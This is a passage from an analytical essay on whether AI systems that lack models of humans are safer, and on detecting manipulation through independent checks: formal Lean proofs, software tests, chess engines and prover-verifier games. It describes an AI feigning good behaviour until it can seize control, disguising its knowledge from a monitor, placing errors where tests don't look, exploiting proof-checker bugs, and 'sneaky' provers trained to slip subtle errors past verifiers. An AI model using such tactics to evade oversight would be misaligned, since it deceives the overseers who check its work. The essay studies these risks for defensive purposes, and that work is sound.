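Garrabrant answered that the people in these methods supply physics knowledge but also oversee how the AI reasons, and their judgments about good reasoning contain a lot of information about humans. Shah agreed. He said that feedback on results, such as whether a bridge design holds its load, can be almost independent of people, but feedback on the process has to reflect how people think unless someone finds a human-independent way to judge reasoning. He guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics AI by ten, a figure he said was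 made up, but add only about 1% in a marketing AI. Shah later said that the discussion had weakened one of the claims he brought to it.

But process feedback also protects people. Without it, an AI would have to discover how to reason for itself, in something like the way evolution did, and might arrive at methods that nobody understands. A bridge can pass every test even though the AI reached the design by reasoning that will fail badly on the next one. Developers who want to avoid human models therefore have to choose between two risks:

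- If people judge the AI's reasoning, it learns about people, and they may be unable to tell whether it is helping or manipulating them.
- If people judge only the results, it learns less about them, but its reasoning may be alien and hard to inspect.

Garrabrant argued that these risks differ in kind and that researchers should study both, particularly since far fewer people were working on AI without human models. Neither Garrabrant nor Shah expected that approach to succeed. Garrabrant had no plan that seemed likely to work and wanted to keep several options open. Shah thought that a plan based on human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

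They agreed more about what to use AI for. Shah supported directing AI towards science and manufacturing and away from marketing and recommendation engines, so that developers would have less reason to build systems good at influencing people. Developers could make this shift without giving up human feedback.

### Finding a useful task

Kumar and Garrabrant discuss several difficulties with their proposal, the most serious being how to make such an AI useful. People usually tell AI systems what they want in vague terms, and working out what they mean takes some knowledge of people.

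If the city tells the AI to minimise the transit system's average journey time, the AI might close the stop outside a small hospital because few people use it. The city could add a rule about hospitals, then others about wheelchair users, night workers and noise. Each rule improves the design but also gives the AI more information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them.

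But some of this information is more dangerous than the rest. The AI needs to know where passengers want to go, but it doesn't need to know which pages of a report the planning committee skips. An audit stays fairly independent as long as the AI knows little about its auditors. Withholding information about the auditors is easier than withholding everything about people, though a clever AI might infer some facts about the committee from what it knows about passengers.

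Some tasks avoid the problem because people can specify them exactly, such as proving a given theorem. But it is less clear how success at these tasks would lead to a better future. Garrabrant admitted in 2021 that there was not much of an answer when people asked what to do instead of modelling humans. One plan, which Garrabrant called unrealistic, was to have an AI work out how to turn Jupiter into a computer, then use it to run safer methods that need far more computing power than is available today.

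An AI without human models might also be less capable. A commenter on the Arbital article doubted that people would give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also thought that an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has a deep flaw that will probably cause trouble in some other way. The second point seems too strong, because a flaw that makes a system dangerous at one task may not matter at another, just as a surgeon whose hands are too shaky to operate can still read scans.

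### Rebuilding what was left out

A capable AI might work out what its developers left out. *Truth and Advantage* gives the example of an AI trained never to consider that the Earth is round. Sooner or later, it will come across some trace of the truth. To prevent this, its developers would have to make it incapable of inventing trigonometry or telescopes, and it would then be of little use as a scientist.

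An AI that designs chips would still receive evidence about humans, because people write its specifications, in units that people chose, for devices that fit in a hand. Steven Byrnes argues that developers could switch off an AI's ability to manipulate people, but that any AI able to teach itself new skills could learn to do it anyway. It would also have a reason to learn, because influencing people helps with almost any goal.

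In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Christiano considers an AI that should answer questions honestly but might learn to predict what a person would say instead. Hiding information about people would make this prediction harder, but the AI could still infer how people think from objects they have made and from the answers it learns from. Christiano calls this approach "security through obscurity" because it relies on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at inferring them.

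Shah thought that an AI's ignorance of people would offer some protection at first. An AI only somewhat smarter than humans probably couldn't plan to feign good behavior until it had the chance to take control, because it would need a good understanding of the people it had to fool. But a much more intelligent AI that wanted more resources might study people and learn enough very quickly. Garrabrant replied that nobody should rely forever on AI that doesn't model humans.

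Another participant suggested that an AI could attack its overseers without knowing they were human, as long as it understood that they were some sort of agent. Garrabrant agreed that an AI that thinks about agents in general is frightening, though less so than one that thinks about humans, and wasn't sure that any very powerful AI could avoid thinking about agents.

### The version that survives

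The proposal probably fails for the most capable systems if it depends on an AI remaining ignorant of people. Garrabrant's boundary is more robust because it does not rely on ignorance alone. If an engineering AI starts to work out how its overseers think, an observer who can recognise thoughts about people will be warned, even if nobody can tell whether those thoughts are honest. The same warning would be useless for a medical adviser, because it has to think about its patients constantly.

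Such a monitor would be hard to build. Garrabrant compared it to a method for keeping racial bias out of credit scores, in which a second program tries to work out an applicant's race from the scoring program's internal activity, and the developer trains the scoring program until the second program can't. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that if the same method were used for knowledge of people, the second program might learn the facts about people itself instead of finding them in the AI. If the second program has too little time to learn them, the AI may be able to disguise what it knows.

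MacDermott's distinction also suggests using the monitor as an alarm and not as a training signal. An AI trained until the alarm stops may have stopped thinking about people, or it may still think about them in a form the monitor doesn't detect.

Developers may not have to exclude human models if they can identify manipulation more directly. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses an AI that predicts what a set of sensors will show. The readings might look normal because nothing is wrong or because someone has tampered with the sensors. ARC has looked for training methods that use the difference between these two mechanisms. Success would count against Garrabrant's pessimism, but sensor tampering is an easier case than selective explanation. A doctor who simplifies to help a patient and one who simplifies to steer him both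 predict what he will notice, and much of their thinking may be the same.

The argument about audits also holds, but more narrowly. Approval is weak evidence of quality when the work was selected to win approval, but a model of humans matters here only if the AI uses it to make that selection. Developers can reduce the problem by judging work on its measured results, though they then lose some of the protection of overseeing the reasoning behind it.

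Neither argument shows how to build an honest explainer. The appendicitis adviser has to know what its patient already understands and which words will confuse him, so it can't do its job without modeling him. Garrabrant's boundary would exclude it along with the manipulators.

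## Detecting manipulation in tasks with independent checks

A medical adviser has to model its patient, but a lot of AI work is not about people. Tyre wondered whether trickery would be easier to notice in such work. The answer depends on three properties that people often confuse: whether the task is about people, whether the system has a model of humans, and whether there is an *independent check*, a test whose result does not depend on whether anyone finds the output convincing.

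Each property can occur without the others. A formula that forecasts the number of bus passengers from the weather and the day of the week is about people, but it contains no information about their minds, and anyone can check its forecasts by counting passengers. A program that selects a site for burying nuclear waste might use only data about rock and water, yet nobody can wait 10,000 years to see whether the site was a good choice.

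| Task | About people? | Human model in the system? | Independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure prediction | No | Hardly any | Yes, by experiment |
| Formal proof by a language model | No | Yes | Yes, once people agree on the statement |
| Program code by a language model | Sometimes | Yes | Partly, since tests miss some errors |
| Chess advice | No | Not in a chess engine, but in a person or language model | Yes, for anyone with a strong engine |
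| Policy advice | Yes | Yes | Slow and partial, and none for disputes about values |
| Marketing | Yes | Yes | Sales are easy to count, but they measure persuasion |

Protein structure prediction has all three properties. Programs such as AlphaFold predict a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence, and they learn from data on proteins, not from writing about people. Laboratories can measure the real shape, and entrants in the CASP competition predict shapes that have been measured but not yet published, so they gain nothing by being persuasive. But because all three properties occur together here, the example can't show which of them matters.

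### A proof that nobody had to believe

A better test came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with Claude, a language model made by his employer, Anthropic. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed.

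The task is not about people, but Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing and certainly has a model of humans. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

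A day after the release, the Lean community certified the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib.
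4. The reasoning is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rested on only Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms matters because an author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. One checker processed nearly 1.5 million declarations in just over three minutes. Two older versions gave no verdict because they didn't support a construction that the proof uses.

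Flattery and threats don't work on a proof checker, but a bug in one could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of such bugs in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner had never seen an AI try this unless someone told it to, but he still built a checker called con-leche to guard against it. It comes with a formal proof, assuming set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. The checkers also worked from an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not reach them.

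These precautions work equally well whether or not the author is honest. Mathematicians did not have to decide whether Claude was trying to inform or mislead them, and Claude could not have used anything it knew about how mathematicians think to get a false proof past the checkers.

### What people still have to judge

A proof checker can't check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

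A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous than a false one. Suppose someone stated the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros with a real part greater than 1. The zeta function has no such zeros, so the statement would be vacuously true, and every checker would correctly accept a short proof of it.

Mathlib's version of the hypothesis takes a couple of lines, and people wrote it before Claude had a proof. Other theorems are much harder to state. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. According to the post, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's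 system proved it. Checking a proof gives much less assurance when an AI also wrote the statement being proved.

Even a correct check can mislead people about what it covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but someone who is truthfully told that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily conclude that a computer has checked the main result.

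People also have to judge explanations of the proof. Reading its 17 million lines at one line per second would take 197 days without sleep, so nearly everyone will rely on a shorter account, and an AI may well write some of these. Someone can check a claim that the proof needs a certain lemma, for example, by deleting the lemma and seeing whether the rest still compiles. But no program can settle whether an account picks out the most important idea or gives earlier mathematicians enough credit. An AI could slant these parts as freely as a message about appendicitis, though the harm would be smaller because the theorem would still be true.

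Finally, someone has to be able to run the check. The Xena post reports that its author tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Riemann proof is easier to check because Sutherland published the exported file with instructions for a test that takes under four minutes on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory.

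### Taking the human model out

The Riemann case shows that a check can work even when the system has a model of people. Removing that model would be difficult, because AI systems can learn it. Williams and colleagues found that they can learn which users to mislead, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that they can learn which replies will persuade people. However, GPT-4o was poor at predicting what particular people would believe after a conversation.

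A developer could try to filter information about people out of the training text, but nearly all of the text contains some. Even a mathematics paper shows which steps its author expected readers to find obvious and which needed a page of explanation, so an AI trained on thousands of papers can learn what mathematicians tend to skip. A developer could instead try to remove knowledge of people from a trained model, but a model that has stopped answering questions about people might still use that knowledge in its work. There seems to be no published test of whether either method removes a language model's general knowledge of people.

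### Code that passes its tests

Program code has weaker checks than formal proof. Suppose an AI writes a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The function passes tests for 2023, 2024 and even 2000, but it fails for 1900, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The tests don't depend on persuasion, but whoever chose them had to guess where the mistakes would be.

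Researchers have measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. A model writes a *patch*, or change to the code, and the benchmark runs tests that the project's developers wrote. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reviews earlier work on these errors. One study found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, and another found that 12.75% of all patches were wrong but passed.

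Later researchers searched harder for wrong patches that pass the tests, and found more of them. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests for code that the original tests never ran. It also created plausible but wrong patches that passed the original tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor looked for inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the correct one, and rejected 26.8% of the passing patches. At that rate, if errors are independent, a project that accepts ten passing patches has about a 96% chance of accepting at least one wrong one (1 − 0.732¹⁰).

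Some of the rejected patches may have been correct. A programmer can often fix a fault in several ways, and a test that requires one particular fix will reject the others. Before its main evaluation, *SWE-ABS* found that new tests for 53 of the 500 problems were tied to details of the reference solution, and revised or removed them.

*SWE-Proof* also compared ways of closing the gap. A formal specification, which states in logic what the code must do for every possible input, closed it, but a structured specification in ordinary language did not narrow it. A proof that the code meets a formal specification rules out all violations, including any that an auditor's search would miss. For the leap-year function, the proof would fail because of 1900, even if nobody had thought of that year. As with the Riemann hypothesis, someone still has to make sure that the specification matches what the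 users want.

Tests that miss accidental errors will also miss deliberate ones in the same places, and a model that can predict which cases programmers usually test could put its errors in the other cases. None of these studies shows that a model hid an error on purpose, and Wen and colleagues found that training can produce errors that tests miss even without any aim to deceive.

Tests also cover only part of what people want from code. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. Unlike a human programmer, the AI had no chance to revise its work after feedback. Maintainers' decisions also depend on their judgment of code quality, so relying on them again makes it possible for an AI to win approval without deserving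 it.

### Advice from dishonest chess players

A strong chess engine can score any move almost perfectly, but a player without one must decide whose advice to trust. Volunteers tried this in two informal games against a computer. In each, a weak player discussed the moves in a group chat with three stronger advisers, one trying to help him win and two secretly trying to make him lose.

The first player won. The liars had mostly suggested good moves in the first half to earn his trust, and the computer then made several mistakes. Yet at the end, he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The honest adviser had hurt his credibility by recommending a queen move that turned out to be bad.

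The second player was new to chess and much weaker than his advisers. He became sure that one of them was lying, but still lost. With time running out, he captured a rook on that adviser's suggestion, although the honest adviser insisted that it was a horrible blunder. He also hadn't realised that there were two liars, and he was confused about chess notation. Two games are far too few to estimate how often liars succeed, but they do show that someone can spot a liar and still follow his bad advice.

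A chess engine would have been much more useful for checking the advice than for identifying the liars. Suppose an honest but mediocre adviser recommends a blunder once every 20 moves, while a skilled liar gives excellent advice for 39 moves and then suggests one losing move. Over 40 moves, the engine will find about two blunders by the honest adviser and only one by the liar. If the player judged them by blunders alone, he would distrust the wrong person. But if he can run the engine before each move, he can reject all three blunders without knowing who was lying.

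Reading the discussion is a less reliable way to detect manipulation than checking with the engine. In a similar experiment with AI agents, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, 2026) found that a language model judging the discussion missed 61% of the deceptive agents.

### Making work easier to check

Sometimes a person reading the work is the only available check, so researchers have tried to make AI solutions easier to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model (the prover) to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model (the verifier) could check. They define checkability by two conditions. Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for solution *z* to problem *x*, and let *h*(*x*) be the prover's own solution.

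- *Completeness*: *h*(*x*) is correct for every problem, and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- *Soundness*: *v*(*x*, *z*) = 0 for every wrong solution *z* that any such prover could write.

Real models only approximate this. In each round, the researchers trained a verifier to recognise correct solutions and then trained the prover in two roles. Both roles earned reward when the verifier accepted a solution, but the solution had to be correct for the "helpful" prover and wrong for the "sneaky" one. The next verifier also learned from the sneaky solutions, so earlier tricks stopped working.

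OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) tested whether training a model for checkability helped people judge its solutions. In the test, 75 people made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution. When the model was trained only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many errors as they did before training. Its solutions had become long and eventually almost unintelligible, though nothing in the training rewarded misleading anyone. When the model was trained for checkability, people could judge its helpful solutions as well as they could before training, but its accuracy improved only half as much as it did when it was trained only for correctness.

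The sneaky prover improved too. Its early solutions contained obvious nonsense, while later ones often had a single small error. In one, a girl is three times as old as a three-year-old, but the solution multiplies by five, a number the problem uses for her father's age. In a pilot study with ten people, the sneaky solutions became harder to judge from round to round. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

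If the pilot result is right, it is evidence against the idea that an AI needs a good model of its audience to mislead it. The sneaky prover was trained only against a small verifier, yet its solutions also became harder for people to judge. But both models had learned from human text, so the experiment doesn't show what an AI with no model of people would do.

The researchers also tested whether a very small classifier could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. By the end of the first round it could do so almost perfectly, probably from superficial differences in style, but in the last round it did little better than guessing. To catch the sneaky prover then, a person would have had to find the actual mistake. That is possible in arithmetic, where a wrong answer requires a wrong step, but not when someone misleads by selecting true facts, since none of the facts is wrong.

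Training one model both to solve problems and to explain them may lower its accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, kept a trained solver fixed and trained a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were correct. A single model trained to do both got 22.3% right. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

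A rewritten solution counted as faithful if it gave the same final answer as the original, and 99.8% did. But it could still reach that answer through different reasoning, which matters to an auditor who wants to know how the solver reasoned, though not to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to testing what the auditor needs by giving a weaker model part of a stronger model's reasoning and seeing whether it can finish the problem. However, the weaker model might also succeed with reasoning that was written to be easy to follow and had little to do with how the stronger model found its answer.

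### Which property makes detection easier

The best evidence favours the independent check. *SWE-Proof* changed the check while keeping the task and the kind of AI the same, and formal specifications exposed wrong patches that had passed the tests. OpenAI's mathematics papers offer a rougher comparison. Three were retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Lean code would not have compiled with such an error in a proof it covered. Neither kind of check requires anyone to work out whether the AI meant to mislead people.

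Manipulation is easier to detect in tasks that aren't about people, probably mainly because those tasks more often have good checks. When a task lacks them, as with the nuclear waste, the people in charge have to rely on the program's reasons, which can be as selective as a doctor's. The bus forecast is about people, but it is much easier to check than the nuclear waste task.

No published study appears to compare how often people detect manipulation by AI systems that have human models and by systems that don't. The comparison is hard because the two systems would have to be equally good at the task. Otherwise, an auditor might catch one more often because it was less competent.

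Chess would be a good setting for studying manipulation because an engine can measure how bad each piece of advice is. Researchers could build two dishonest advisers that recommend equally bad blunders. One would pick its blunders at random, and the other would pick those that a model trained on human games predicted the player would accept. If players accepted the second adviser's blunders more often, the difference would show how much a model of human play helps a deceiver. The researchers could then give the players an engine to check the advice and see whether the difference disappeared.
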